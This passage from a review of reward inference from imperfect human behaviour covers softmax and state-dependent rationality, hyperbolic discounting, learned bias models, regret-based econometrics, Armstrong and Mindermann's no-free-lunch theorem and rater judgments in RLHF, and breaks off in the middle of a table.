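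A bound that is too strict excludes the true reward, but the constant reward always stays in the set, so the set is never empty and the designer sees no contradiction. Kim and colleagues suggest starting with loose bounds and tightening them while checking the results on separate data. *Reward Compatibility* (2025) defines the set for an expert whose shortfall lies in a known range. A minimum above zero would exclude the constant reward, but the designer would then have to know a lower bound on the expert's shortfall as well as an upper bound.

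### Skill that varies with the situation

All these methods give each person one level of skill for the whole task. Chess offers a good check on this, because the engine's values allow an analyst to measure skill separately in different kinds of position. Regan did so with a newer version of the model, which also uses the engine's evaluations at several search depths. For players rated 2,000 to 2,200 at a senior team championship, the moves gave these ratings:

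| Moves included | Rating from the moves |
|---|---|
| All moves | 2,175 |
| At most 30 seconds spent | 2,860 |
| 5 to 10 minutes spent | 1,460 |
| Positions with at most half the usual expected loss | 1,635 |
| Positions with at least twice the usual expected loss | 2,345 |
| At most 3 minutes left on the clock | 1,540 |

The figures for time spent don't show that thinking makes people play worse, because players decide how long to think. They probably move quickly when the right move is obvious and slowly when they are in trouble. Adjusting for the engine's values doesn't remove this selection effect, because those values don't capture enough of what makes a position hard for a person.

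The other rows are harder to explain that way. Players thought for about the same time in safe and dangerous positions, yet they did much worse than the model predicted in the safe ones and better in the dangerous ones. Having less time also seems to lower skill. Regan measured play in rapid games at about 240 points below play in slow games, and blitz at about 575 points below.

Lerner (2024), in *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality*, proposes letting β vary with the situation s. The probability of a trajectory is then proportional to

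exp(Σ β(s) × r(s)),

where the sum runs over the situations that the person passes through. The scale ambiguity now arises in every situation separately. If someone chooses almost at random in endgames, either they are bad at endgames or endgames matter little to them. An engine could settle this in chess, but an analyst who is trying to learn the reward has nothing to compare with.

Lerner's remedy is to observe several people who share a reward but have different strengths, and to assume that both β and the reward are weighted sums of known features. This assumption limits how β and the reward can vary between situations. Without it, if everyone is careless in endgames, we could halve the reward there and double everyone's β without changing the predictions. Lerner recovered the parameters of a simulated agent in a small gridworld but did not complete the planned experiments with human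 data.

Another approach is to change people's skill on purpose. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) assumes that people attend to some features of the reward and neglect others, so it gives each feature its own β. The robot identifies features that a person may have neglected in their first demonstrations and asks for new demonstrations that attend to them. It then fits one reward to both sets, with a high β for the requested features in the second set. If a person keeps a cup away from a laptop only after being asked to think about the laptop, the method attributes the earlier behaviour to inattention.

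The change in β is an assumption, because the robot sets the high value itself instead of estimating it. People may also exaggerate whatever they have just been asked about, and the method would then overestimate how much they care about it.

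## The view that systematic mistakes must be modelled

Someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit makes very consistent choices. Most of the methods described so far would infer that this person values smoking and has a high β. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, use this example to argue that people's errors are systematic. Impatience, false beliefs and failure to plan far enough ahead each produce a different pattern of mistakes.

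A single skill number cannot capture such patterns, because softmax makes the chance of an error depend only on how much value the error loses. An impatient person may make a large error when a temptation is close and none when it is far away. The bias term in IRLEED cannot capture this pattern either, since it changes the weight on a feature by the same amount everywhere.

### Giving in to a doughnut

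Evans and colleagues model impatience with hyperbolic discounting. A reward d steps away counts for 1/(1 + kd) of its full value, where k measures the person's impatience. With a k of 1 per day, someone prefers $100 today to $110 tomorrow. They also prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30, but switch to the $100 when the 30th day arrives.

In one of their examples, Alice sets out for a vegetarian cafe by the shortest route, which passes a doughnut shop. She turns off and eats there, although another branch of the same shop was closer to her starting point. Suppose the cafe is worth 10 to her, a doughnut is worth 6, and k is 1 per step.

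| | Closer branch | Shop on the route | Cafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 7 steps: 6/8 = 0.75 | 8 steps: 6/9 = 0.67 | 10 steps: 10/11 = 0.91 |
| Beside the shop | | 1 step: 6/2 = 3.0 | 3 steps: 10/4 = 2.5 |

Alice prefers the cafe when she sets out but the doughnut when she is beside the shop. Evans and colleagues call her Naive because she expects her later self to weigh the options as she does now. A Sophisticated agent with the same preferences foresees that her preference will change. If a 12-step detour avoids the shop, the cafe is still worth 10/13, or 0.77, at the start, which is more than either doughnut shop, so the Sophisticated agent takes the detour.

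Under a softmax model without impatience, Alice's trip is a mistake whatever she wants, since even a doughnut lover would do better to go to the closer branch. Suppose each step lowers utility by 0.1 and β is 1. The analyst thinks it equally likely that Alice values the cafe at 10 and doughnuts at 6, or the other way round. A doughnut lover would waste only one step and would make this trip 47% of the time, while a cafe lover would lose 3.8 and would make it 2% of the time. The analyst therefore becomes 96% confident that Alice prefers doughnuts, and grows more confident each time she gives in.

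### Inferring reward, beliefs and impatience together

Evans and colleagues avoid this conclusion by considering many possible agents. Each one has a reward, a set of beliefs about the world, a value of k, a level of random noise and a type (Naive, Sophisticated or not impatient at all). Bayes' rule then gives

P(agent | actions) ∝ P(actions | agent) × P(agent).

They calculate P(actions | agent) by working out what that agent would plan, given its beliefs and impatience, and applying softmax to the discounted values. They then add up the probabilities over a grid of possible agents.

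The remaining explanations for Alice's trip are that her choices are very noisy or that she is Naive. If she is Naive, we can infer a lot about her preferences from the trip. In the example above, with a doughnut worth 6, the cafe must be worth between 8.25 and 12. She would have gone to the closer branch if the cafe were worth less, and walked past the shop if it were worth more.

A person's beliefs can also explain their choices. Someone who takes the long route to the cafe may be avoiding doughnuts, or may have wanted to eat at the noodle shop on that route, not knowing it was closed. The method keeps both explanations and weights each by how well it fits the observed choice.

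Evans and colleagues also tested their method on three trips by one person, who ate at the doughnut shop twice and took the long route to the cafe once. It gave a 59% probability that the person prefers the cafe. A model that left out impatience inferred a preference for doughnuts and could explain the detour only as noise. The 59% depends on the analyst's starting assumptions, and it rises if the analyst assumes that high noise is less likely.

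No one knows the true preferences of an imaginary diner, so Evans and colleagues compared their results with people's judgments. Of 50 people who saw the three trips, 54% thought the diner preferred the cafe, with a margin of error of 7 points, so opinion may have been evenly split. The evidence was clearer when 120 people first saw the diner choose the cafe twice, then rated temptation as the best explanation for a trip like Alice's. Without that background, other participants more often suggested that the diner didn't know about the closer branch or liked the other one better. These results show that the model's inferences are roughly like people's, but people could be wrong in the same way.

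### Learning the bias from data

Modelling the wrong bias can do harm. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a student who underestimates the work a paper needs. The student expects it to take two weeks, allows a month, and still misses the deadline after several late nights. An analyst who wrongly assumed the student was impatient might infer that the student enjoys writing late at night, and an assistant built on that inference might delete the draft so that the student could enjoy writing it again.

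Shah and colleagues therefore tried to learn the bias. They treat a person as a planner, a rule that turns a situation and a reward into a policy, and represent the planner with a neural network. Training can either adjust the network to fit known rewards, or hold the network fixed and adjust the rewards until the network reproduces the person's behaviour.

Without further assumptions this can't work, because some planner fits the behaviour under any reward. Shah and colleagues assume throughout that a person plans in the same way in similar tasks. Their two algorithms each add one more assumption:

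- Algorithm 1 assumes that the analyst knows the reward in some tasks. It trains the network on those tasks, then holds it fixed and infers the rewards in the others.
- Algorithm 2 assumes that the person is close to optimal. It first trains the network to imitate simulated optimal agents and uses it to infer provisional rewards from the person's behaviour. It then adjusts the network and the rewards together.

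They tested both on random 14-by-14 gridworlds with six simulated demonstrators: an optimal agent, a Naive agent, a Sophisticated agent, a myopic agent that saw only nearby rewards, and two agents that misjudged the risk of slipping off course. The overconfident agent overestimated the probability of a move's most likely outcome, and the underconfident agent underestimated it. Each agent also had a noisy version that chose by softmax. Algorithm 1 learned from 7,000 policies with known rewards and inferred the rewards behind 1,000 more.

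The table shows how much of the maximum reward an optimal planner would earn by pursuing the inferred reward. The two "assumed" columns use the same kind of network, trained to imitate an optimal agent or a softmax one. The last column replaces the network with exact calculation and assumes the demonstrator is close to optimal.

| Demonstrator | Optimal assumed | Softmax assumed | Algorithm 1 | Algorithm 2 | Exact planner |
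|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 87% | 74% | 87% | 89% | 98% |
| Naive | 86% | 74% | 91% | 88% | 96% |
| Myopic | 83% | 77% | 81% | 83% | 88% |
| Overconfident | 88% | 71% | 82% | 87% | 98% |
| Naive, noisy | 53% | 77% | 99% | 76% | 48% |
| Overconfident, noisy | 7% | 84% | 79% | 86% | 9% |
| Average of all 12 | 67% | 80% | 90% | 86% | 72% |

On average, learning the planner worked better than assuming one. The gain came mostly from robustness. The algorithms usually did about as well as the better of the two fixed assumptions, and the analyst did not have to know which one that was.

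However, using the network reduced the reward recovered. With an optimal demonstrator, the exact planner recovered 98% of the reward, about ten points more than either algorithm. Shah and colleagues conclude that this loss is much larger than the benefit of learning the bias. The exact planner made no allowance for bias, yet it did better than both algorithms for every demonstrator without noise, including the five biased ones. It failed badly only when there was noise. The test may have made bias too easy to ignore because, as Shah and colleagues note, a demonstrator who eventually reaches the best square reveals where it is, and knowing that is enough to earn most of the reward.

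Algorithm 2 also depended on starting from an optimal planner. Without that start, the inferred rewards earned only 3% of the maximum on average. Yet this version predicted the demonstrators' actions on new maps better than any other. For the optimal demonstrator, it was right 72% of the time, compared with 64% for the full algorithm. Choosing a method by how well it predicted behaviour would therefore have favoured the version that had learned almost nothing about the reward.

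### Why a biased person can reveal more

Alice's lapse narrowed down how much she values the cafe, which a perfectly patient person's trip would not have done. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) show in *Human irrationality* that many kinds of bias can likewise reveal more about an agent's values than rational behaviour would, because a rational agent's behaviour shows which action is best but often not by how much.

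Suppose one action is worth θ and the other is worth 0. A rational agent always takes the first, whether θ is 1 or 3. A softmax agent with β = 1 takes it 73% of the time if θ is 1 and 95% of the time if θ is 3, so an analyst who knows β can work out θ from how often the agent takes the first action.

To study other biases, Chan and colleagues start from the Bellman equation, which defines the value of a situation s for an optimal agent:

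V(s) = max over a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) × (r + γV(s′)).

Here a is an action, s′ is a possible next situation, r is the immediate reward, and γ sets how much the future counts. Changing different parts of the equation produces different biases. Replacing the maximum with softmax adds noise, changing the probabilities P gives optimism or an illusion of control, distorting r gives loss aversion, and lowering γ gives impatience. Chan and colleagues simulated eight biases on small random problems, with an analyst who knew the bias exactly. Each bias except the one that distorts gains and losses made the reward easier to infer, at some strength, than rational behaviour did.

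They found the same effect with a simulated driver merging between two cars. The analyst had to work out which of four weights the driver put on speed. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way whatever the weight, so the analyst learned almost nothing. A driver who planned only three steps ahead tried to overtake by leaving the road if the weight on speed was high enough. The analyst learned about as much from this driver as from ruling out two of the four weights.

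These results show what an analyst could learn with a perfect model of the bias, which nobody has for real people. Chan and colleagues also found that treating a biased agent as merely noisy can be worse than ignoring its behaviour. But they found that an analyst who models the right kind of bias with the wrong strength often does better than one who assumes softmax.

### Limited planning

Alice knew where the cafe was, but people also miss good options because those options are hard to find. Softmax does not account for this difficulty. If two mazes have equally good exits at the same distance, softmax predicts the same behaviour in both, even if finding the way out takes much more thought in one.

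Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023), in *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, give each agent a planning budget, such as the number of steps it looks ahead. The chance of an action is then

P(a) = Σ P(b) × P(a | reward, b),

where b is the budget and the sum runs over all possible budgets. The analyst infers the reward together with each agent's typical budget. This sounds expensive, but a search 20 steps deep passes through every shallower depth on the way, so trying all the budgets takes no longer than trying the largest.

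Jacob and colleagues tested the method on five simulated agents that looked 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 steps ahead in mazes with five exits. It recovered these budgets almost perfectly and predicted 44% of the agents' next moves, compared with 20% for a softmax model. The softmax model gave all five agents much the same β, so it did not detect their differences in skill.

The rewards were harder to recover. Jacob and colleagues attribute the remaining prediction errors to wrong estimates of what each exit was worth, even though the agents planned exactly as the model assumed. On human data, including chess games, the method predicted choices at least as well as softmax, and players with larger inferred budgets tended to be more skilled. But chess players want to win, so the chess test shows more about whether the method can measure skill than whether it can discover what people want.

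*Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (2020) also models the agent's plan. The agent acts on its current plan and updates it along the way, so an observer has to infer both the goal and the plan.

### Players who are still learning

People who are learning a game make mistakes that fade with experience. Economists who infer payoffs from play have usually assumed that this learning is over and that the players have reached a Nash equilibrium, in which no player could do better by changing only their own strategy. Nekipelov, Syrgkanis and Tardos (2015), in *Econometrics for Learning Agents*, assume only that players end up with little regret. A player's regret is the average payoff of the best single action in hindsight minus the average payoff the player got.

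Regret depends on the unknown payoff, so an analyst can calculate it for every candidate value. Nekipelov and colleagues keep every pair (v, ε) for which a player who values the prize at v would have regret of at most ε. They applied this method to advertisers bidding for space beside Microsoft's search results, and estimated that bids were commonly as much as 40% below true values. For most advertisements the regret was well above zero, which suggests that the bidders were still learning. Nobody knew the true values, so the study did not test how accurate the estimates were.

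Nisan and Noti (2018), in *A "Quantal Regret" Method for Structural Econometrics in Repeated Games*, used laboratory games in which the experimenters had set the payoffs. In one game, a player chooses Up or Down while an opponent chooses Left or Right. Down pays 9 against Left and 10 against Right. Up pays an unknown x against Left and 0 against Right. Over 200 rounds, opponents chose Left 68% of the time and players chose Up 11% of the time.

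In equilibrium, a player who mixes Up and Down must expect the same payoff from both, so 0.68x = 0.68 × 9 + 0.32 × 10, which makes x about 13.7. The whole number with the least regret is 13, while the true value was 10.

Nisan and Noti's improvement is to average over all the candidate values, with weights that fall exponentially as regret rises:

| Candidate x | Regret | Weight, exp(−3 × regret) |
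|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| 10 | 0.33 | 0.37 |
| 13 | 0.12 | 0.70 |
| 17 | 2.08 | 0.002 |

Playing Down so often would have been a much bigger mistake if x were 17 than playing Up now and then would have been if x were 9, so the average falls below 13, to about 10.2.

Over 108 sessions of such games, the typical error was 3.4 for the equilibrium method, 3.3 for least regret and 2.3 for the weighted average. In a laboratory version of the usual search-advertising auction, the errors were about 9.8, 8.0 and 5.1. *An Experimental Evaluation of Regret-Based Econometrics* (2016) had already tried the least-regret method on the auction data, and Nisan and Noti describe the method's advantage over equilibrium methods as small and usually not statistically significant. Dropping the equilibrium assumption was therefore not enough. The gain came from also allowing for imperfect learning, although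 some of it may arise because averages avoid extreme estimates. This is stronger evidence than the gridworld results, because the players were real people and the answers were known.

Inference was easier because only one payoff at a time was unknown. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) prove that low regret alone can reveal an agent's best action but not its full reward. Someone who always picks the first option has no regret whether that option is the only good one or all the options are equally good. By contrast, an agent whose choices settle into a softmax pattern keeps trying the worse options at rates that reflect their value, so an analyst who knows β can recover the whole reward, up to an added constant. As Chan and colleagues also argue, the agent's mistakes help reveal its reward.

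### Decoding rewards in competitive games

Liao, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games*, use softmax mistakes to infer payoffs in games where one player's gain is the other's loss. They assume a quantal response equilibrium, in which both players choose by softmax, given how the opponent really plays. For the first player,

log(P(a) / P(1)) = β × (average payoff of a − average payoff of action 1),

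where action 1 is any fixed action used for comparison. If the players have m and n actions, this gives m + n − 2 equations. With three actions each, there are four equations, which can't determine a table of nine unrelated payoffs. If the payoffs are weighted sums of four features or fewer, the equations may determine the weights, and Liao and colleagues give the exact condition. When it fails, their method returns the whole set of payoffs that fit, within a fixed limit on the size of the weights.

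They take β as known. *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (Virk, Amaglobeli and Syed, 2025) starts from an earlier version of the same framework and estimates β too. Choices alone can't separate β from the scale of the rewards, so Virk and colleagues fix the overall size of the reward weights in advance. If that size is wrong, the estimated weights are all too large or too small by the same factor, but their ratios are still right.

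Both teams tested their methods on simulated players who met the methods' assumptions. Unlike single-agent models, the methods account for an opponent's behaviour. But they give both players the same β and assume that each responds to the other's actual habits. A player who systematically misjudged the opponent would distort the inferred payoffs.

### Can a rich enough model explain anything?

The main objection to modelling mistakes is that an analyst with enough biases to choose from can explain any behaviour. If Alice ate doughnuts every day for a year, she could still be a cafe lover with a large k. The smoker may want to quit or may only say so. More data of the same kind doesn't help, because both explanations predict the same choices.

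Defenders of the approach reply that softmax is also a model of mistakes, and often a false one, so refusing to model bias doesn't avoid the problem. Bayesian inference also gives less weight to explanations that fit only under special conditions. Alice's trip fits the Naive explanation only if the cafe's value lies in a narrow range, which counts against that explanation unless there is other evidence for it. Evans and colleagues report how probable each explanation is in such cases, and don't claim to find a single answer.

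Shah and colleagues assume that a person's biases stay the same across tasks. If impatience explains the doughnuts, the same k should explain Alice's choices on other routes with other temptations. They concede that this is a strong assumption, since people probably have different biases in different kinds of task. They also had to assume either that some rewards are known or that people are close to optimal. When they removed the assumption of near-optimality from Algorithm 2, it failed almost completely.

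The reply works best when the analyst can study people's mistakes in tasks with known rewards, such as laboratory games or chess, and then apply the same error model elsewhere. This is much harder in the smoker's case, because the analyst would need to know what the smoker really wants in some similar situation, and would face the same problem there.

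## The view that behaviour alone cannot settle what an agent wants

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that the smoker's problem affects every attempt to infer reward from behaviour. Even an analyst who knew what a person would do in every possible situation could not work out what the person wants without assuming something about the person's mistakes.

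### Planners and rewards

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person as a pair (p, R), where R is the person's reward and p is their planner, which turns any reward into a policy. The planner contains all of the person's rationality and biases, because it determines how they would behave whatever they wanted. The analyst sees only the person's policy π, so a pair fits the evidence if p(R) = π.

Suppose someone can smoke or abstain each day, and always smokes. At least three pairs fit:

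| Planner | Reward for smoking | Reward for abstaining | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational: takes the option with the higher reward | 1 | 0 | Smokes |
| Anti-rational: takes the option with the lower reward | −1 | 0 | Smokes |
| Indifferent: smokes whatever the rewards are | 0 | 0 | Smokes |

Someone who wanted to help would buy cigarettes for the first person and hide them from the second. It would make no difference to the third which they did.

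The indifferent planner also proves the general result that behaviour alone cannot rule out any reward. For any policy and any reward, a planner that ignores the reward and always produces that policy will fit the behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann call this result a no-free-lunch theorem, the usual name for a proof that no method can succeed without assumptions.

They also borrow a theorem about the loss this ignorance can cause. If an assistant can't rule out any reward, then for every strategy there is some reward under which it loses at least half the worst possible loss. With two actions and rewards between −1 and 1, the worst possible loss is 2, from taking an action worth −1 when the other is worth 1. An assistant that chooses by tossing a coin loses 1 on average in that case, and no other strategy has a better worst case.

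### Why more environments do not help

Watching people in new circumstances often reveals more about their rewards, but it cannot settle what they want without an assumption about how rational they are. A rational smoker who keeps smoking at $10 a pack but stops at $20 values a pack at between $10 and $20. An anti-rational smoker who hates cigarettes and likes losing money would behave in exactly the same way. The theorem already covers all such experiments, because it starts from the complete policy, which specifies what the agent does in every situation.

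This ambiguity is more serious than the one over the scale of rewards, because reversing the sign of the reward makes the best policy the worst one. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) shows that even a softmax agent's behaviour determines its reward only up to a term that depends on the situation. That ambiguity is also less serious, because neither it nor the scale of rewards changes which policy is best in the environment the analyst observed.

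### Why simplicity does not help

The hypothesis that a smoker is anti-rational is strange, and we might hope to dismiss it by preferring simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a pair's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, known as its Kolmogorov complexity.

Suppose the shortest program that reproduces everything a person would do is a million bits long. Adding an instruction to apply the planner to the reward turns any planner-reward pair that fits the person's behaviour into such a program. If that instruction takes 100 bits, no pair that fits can be shorter than 999,900 bits.

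All three kinds of pair in the table can be built from the million-bit program. The indifferent planner just runs it. For the rational planner, the reward is 1 for whatever the program would do and 0 for anything else, and the anti-rational planner uses the negative of that reward. If the extra code takes another 100 bits, each of these "degenerate" pairs is within 200 bits of the simplest possible pair.

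We can also reverse the sign of the true reward and make the true planner treat every reward as its negative. This leaves the behaviour unchanged and adds very little code. A program that minimises a quantity is about as short as one that maximises it, so simplicity gives us little reason to prefer a person's real goals to their exact opposite.

The proof assumes a "reasonable" programming language, meaning one in which operations such as reversing a sign or finding a maximum take little code. Someone could design a language in which the true pair is a single symbol and every other pair is enormously long. There is no agreed definition of a reasonable language, but choosing that one would be hard to justify without already knowing the true pair. Counting running time as well as program length doesn't help, because the indifferent planner runs about as fast as the policy itself.

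Machine-learning methods use other kinds of simplicity, such as a penalty on large weights in a network. In an introduction to a blog post by Armstrong, Rohin Shah points out that the proof doesn't clearly extend to these other kinds, although Shah takes the proof as a sign that they would fail too.

### Is the true pair more complex?

Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the true pair is *more* complex than the degenerate ones, so that a preference for simplicity would lead an analyst away from it. They offer this as a conjecture and give three reasons:

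- The true pair has to specify the strength of every bias in every situation. In anchoring, for example, an irrelevant number, such as the last digits of someone's social security number, changes what they will pay for something. The effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine.
- People disagree about what counts as a mistake. Judgments differ between cultures, and one person's answers can change with the order of the questions.
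- Philosophers and economists have looked for a simple rule for separating wants from mistakes, and none has succeeded.

These reasons show that the true pair is complex, but the degenerate pairs are complex too, because each contains the person's entire policy. The true pair could be the simplest of all if the shortest way to reproduce someone's behaviour is to represent what they want and then plan imperfectly. Even a small difference in length would matter, because the usual simplicity prior halves a pair's probability for each extra bit, so a pair that is 20 bits shorter is about a million times more probable. The proof therefore leaves open whether simplicity would favour a degenerate pair. The argument that a reward can be confused with its opposite is stronger, because it doesn't depend on the conjecture.

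The argument may also prove too much. A law of physics that lists everything that ever happens is barely more complex than the simplest correct theory, yet physicists rely on simplicity with great success. One difference is that a physicist who only wants predictions can use any theory that predicts correctly, while an assistant has to act on the reward, and pairs that make identical predictions can call for opposite actions. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) raises the broader concern that nobody has shown why simplicity should guide decisions when several theories fit the evidence equally well.

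### The easy version of the problem

In *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*, Paul Christiano reaches a similar conclusion without a theorem. He imagines an analyst who has unlimited computing power and a table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations, and who must find any reasonable approximation to what the person wants. He considers even this problem wide open.

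More accurate predictions of a person's behaviour don't settle what the person wants. In the gridworld tests by Shah and colleagues, for example, the version that predicted behaviour best had learned almost nothing about the reward. An AI with a perfect model of a person can imitate that person, mistakes included. To do better than the person, it needs a model of their mistakes, so that it knows which parts of their behaviour to discard. Christiano therefore calls the error model "the main affair".

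Christiano also doubts that we could find the answer by asking what the human brain is optimising. The most likely principled answer to that question is reproductive success, which isn't what people want an AI to pursue for them.

Christiano accepts that inference from behaviour works in narrow tasks, such as driving from one place to another, where people are roughly rational and a simple error model is roughly right. The problem arises in tasks such as designing a city, where we would want an AI to do better than the experts it learned from.

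### How much must an analyst assume?

People often agree when they judge each other's wants and mistakes, so Armstrong and Mindermann don't conclude that inference is hopeless. To agree, people must share some assumptions that go beyond the evidence, which Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions. Each one favours one account of an agent's wants and mistakes over another that predicts the same behaviour.

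All methods for estimating reward rely on some assumption of this kind. Softmax models usually require β to be at least zero, which excludes the anti-rational planner. IRLEED penalises large biases, which amounts to assuming that people are right on average. Researchers disagree about how many such assumptions an analyst needs.

One modest assumption is that people are fairly competent. A comment on *reward learning summary*, a 2017 post by Armstrong, suggests favouring planners that would do well if given a random reward, since evolution would tend to produce them. This counts against the anti-rational and indifferent planners. *Finding Goals in the World Model*, from 2022, combines a similar assumption with a preference for simple goals. This preference also counts against the remaining degenerate pair, in which a rational person's goal is to do exactly what they do, because such a goal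 has to list every quirk of their behaviour.

Together, these two assumptions seem to rule out all three degenerate pairs, but choosing between plausible explanations is harder. The assumptions don't help with the case of the smoker who wants to quit, because "enjoys smoking" is about as simple a goal as "wants to be healthy", and the smoker is much better at pursuing it.

A reader of Armstrong's post argued for a few obvious constraints. Someone who picks up a knife and makes a sandwich, when they could have stabbed themselves, is probably neither anti-rational nor indifferent. Armstrong agreed that such examples rule out many rewards, but said that a vast number remain, and that adding enough examples to exclude them would mean writing the person's reward by hand. Shah replied that the assumptions might be false. If people's actions are making the future worse than random actions would,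 an AI that assumes people are competent could infer that they want a bad future.

More recent work has mostly clarified which assumptions are needed. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that a policy alone doesn't determine an agent's reward, beliefs and patience, and that economists and AI researchers use different assumptions to infer them because they have different goals. Abdel Sadek and colleagues get their strongest guarantees from softmax, but they point out that it isn't a realistic model of limited reasoning, since a perfect softmax agent has to know the exact value of every action. They suggest the less ambitious goal of finding a reward that leads to good behaviour when an AI optimises it in a new environment, whether or not it is the true one.

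### Reports and regrets

Asking smokers whether they want to quit gives evidence about their reward only if we assume that their answers mean something. The complete policy already includes everything a person would say, so a degenerate planner-reward pair predicts those answers too.

Armstrong's post *Normative assumptions* (2017) gives an example in which a normative assumption settles part of what a person wants, but not all of it. The person is given either a sword or an iPhone, and says they are happy if it is the sword and unhappy if it is the iPhone. If we assume that expressions of regret are accurate, the person prefers the sword. They could still be anti-rational, though, if they also want to hide this preference and fail completely at lying.

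More evidence now helps. Suppose the person also tries to get the sword whenever they can. An anti-rational planner would have avoided it, so the analyst would need a more complicated planner, one that is rational about getting gifts and anti-rational about discussing them. Once we trust the person's regrets, we can count this added complexity against such explanations.

People don't always report their regrets accurately. A person may praise a disappointing present because the relative who gave it is in the room. The analyst then needs rules for when to believe people, and asking them whether they were sincere only produces another statement to interpret.

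Another post in the series, also called *Normative assumptions*, shows how much our judgments depend on context. If people offer more for a product after hearing a high random number, nearly everyone calls it a bias. If they offer more because the seller complimented them, it is less clear whether that is a bias. If they know the exchange will be broadcast, paying more to a polite seller seems reasonable. In each case something other than the product changes what people offer, and we call the change a mistake only when we think its cause shouldn't matter to them.

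Sammy Martin, commenting on Armstrong's *Learning human preferences* (2020), proposes comparing what people do with what they approve of. Both depend on the same preferences but are subject to different biases. People are more impatient in their actions than in their stated preferences, for example, so a gap between the two may reveal a bias. This approach seems the most promising for the smoker, though it can't show on its own whether the smoking or the disapproval is the mistake. Martin accepts that an analyst would still need some labelled examples of biases, but hopes fewer would be enough.

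### Looking inside the mind

Two people who behave identically may be thinking differently. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, a poker player with a strong hand calls a confident opponent's bet. The player may want the money and have worked out from the cards that they will probably win. Or they may have exactly the opposite reward in this situation, wanting to lose in order to flatter the opponent, and have taken the opponent's confidence as a sign of a better hand.

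Seeing the player's reasoning would settle what the player wants, but only if the analyst knows which part of the brain, or which variable in a program, represents the chance of winning. One version of the player estimates that chance from the cards and calls if it is above a half, while the other estimates it from the opponent's manner and calls if it is below a half.

Even knowing an agent's whole mechanism may not be enough to determine what it wants. Armstrong describes a machine that presses one button until an outsider flips a switch, and then presses another. Flipping the switch could have overridden what the machine wants, freed it from a constraint or changed its tastes. The full program is only a few lines long, but reading it does not show which description is right.

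A follow-up to Armstrong's 2020 post, also titled *Learning human preferences*, suggests adding assumptions about how minds are organised. If preferences change more slowly than beliefs, for instance, an analyst could use that difference to tell them apart. In Armstrong's optimistic scenario, a few labelled examples teach an algorithm roughly what a preference is, and it can then use the whole psychology literature as evidence. In the pessimistic scenario, biases and preferences share so much of the brain's machinery that the algorithm goes wrong whenever it moves beyond the examples. In a talk the same year, Armstrong guessed that the first 2% of the work might be the hardest.

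Evidence about brains and evolution weakens the degenerate explanations. A smoker with no preferences at all shouldn't have cravings, and it is hard to see how evolution could have produced an anti-rational animal. The formal theorem doesn't cover such evidence, because it assumes the analyst has only the policy and the environment. Testing predictions in new situations can't by itself exclude degenerate explanations, even when the analyst has seen only part of someone's behaviour, because anyone with a model that predicts well can build a degenerate pair from its predictions. It is harder to decide whether a craving counts as part of what the smoker wants or as an obstacle to it, and knowing where cravings come from doesn't settle the question.

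### Why the chess studies escape

In the chess studies, the rules of the game define the reward, so only the planner has to be estimated. This excludes the anti-rational explanation, which requires a player who wants to lose. When a player gives away a queen for nothing, Regan and Haworth can count it as a mistake without asking whether the player wanted to keep the queen.

In antichess, players try to lose their pieces. A record of their moves would look like terrible chess to someone who didn't know this. Pav's regression could give pawns a negative value in antichess only because Pav knew what counted as winning.

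Some chess players, such as a parent playing a small child, don't try to win. But Pav wants to know how much a knight helps someone win, not what each player wants. Games like the parent's add errors to the data, but they don't cast doubt on winning as the standard.

A known goal also lets researchers study other things about the players, such as their beliefs. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of tennis, where the server's reward is 1 for winning the game and 0 otherwise. Knowing this reward helps researchers infer what servers believe about their chances, although researchers still have to restrict the form those beliefs can take. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, likewise measure how far an agent's behaviour pursues a known utility function. A known goal doesn't remove confounders or selection effects,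 but better data can reduce both.

### Where judgments of AI outputs fall

Some judgments of AI outputs, like chess moves, can be checked for correctness. Examples include who the president of South Africa is, what a sum comes to, and whether a program passes its tests. A rater who prefers the wrong answer in these cases has made a mistake, and a developer can count how often that happens.

Developers also rely on raters for questions that have no such standard, like how cautious medical advice should be or how much detail an explanation needs. A rater who consistently picks longer answers may value detail, or may value brevity but mistake length for effort, and the choices fit both explanations.

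Standard RLHF settles what raters want by assuming that they tend to prefer the better answer. This rules out anti-rational raters, but counts any preference that raters share as part of the reward. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) concludes that RLHF can produce useful policies, but that the reward it learns is only partly identifiable and doesn't measure people's welfare without further assumptions. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) criticises AI researchers for largely adopting the idea that behaviour reveals values without considering alternatives.

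A developer can write rules for raters that set a standard for judging some of their choices. If the rules say that the shorter of two equally accurate answers is better, a rater who chooses the longer one has made an error by that standard. The developer has then supplied the reward, as the rules of chess do, but still has to find out whether it matches what users want.

Many comparisons involve both kinds of judgment. A pharmacist can check the dose in an answer about a medicine, but can't look up how strongly the answer should urge the reader to see a doctor. The rater gives one overall preference, and the reward model is trained on that preference, with no record of which consideration decided it.

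## How much does a wrong model of errors cost?

Every method of inferring reward makes an assumption about how people err, and that assumption is never exactly right. If a slightly wrong assumption leads to only a slightly wrong reward, developers can treat everyone as a softmax chooser and accept a small loss. If it can lead to a very wrong reward, they need to model people's actual mistakes, and even a good model may not be accurate enough.

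### Three measures of harm

Suppose three answers are really worth 3, 2.9 and 0, and three analysts infer different values for them:

| Inferred values | Squared error | Order | Loss from picking the top answer |
|---|---|---|---|
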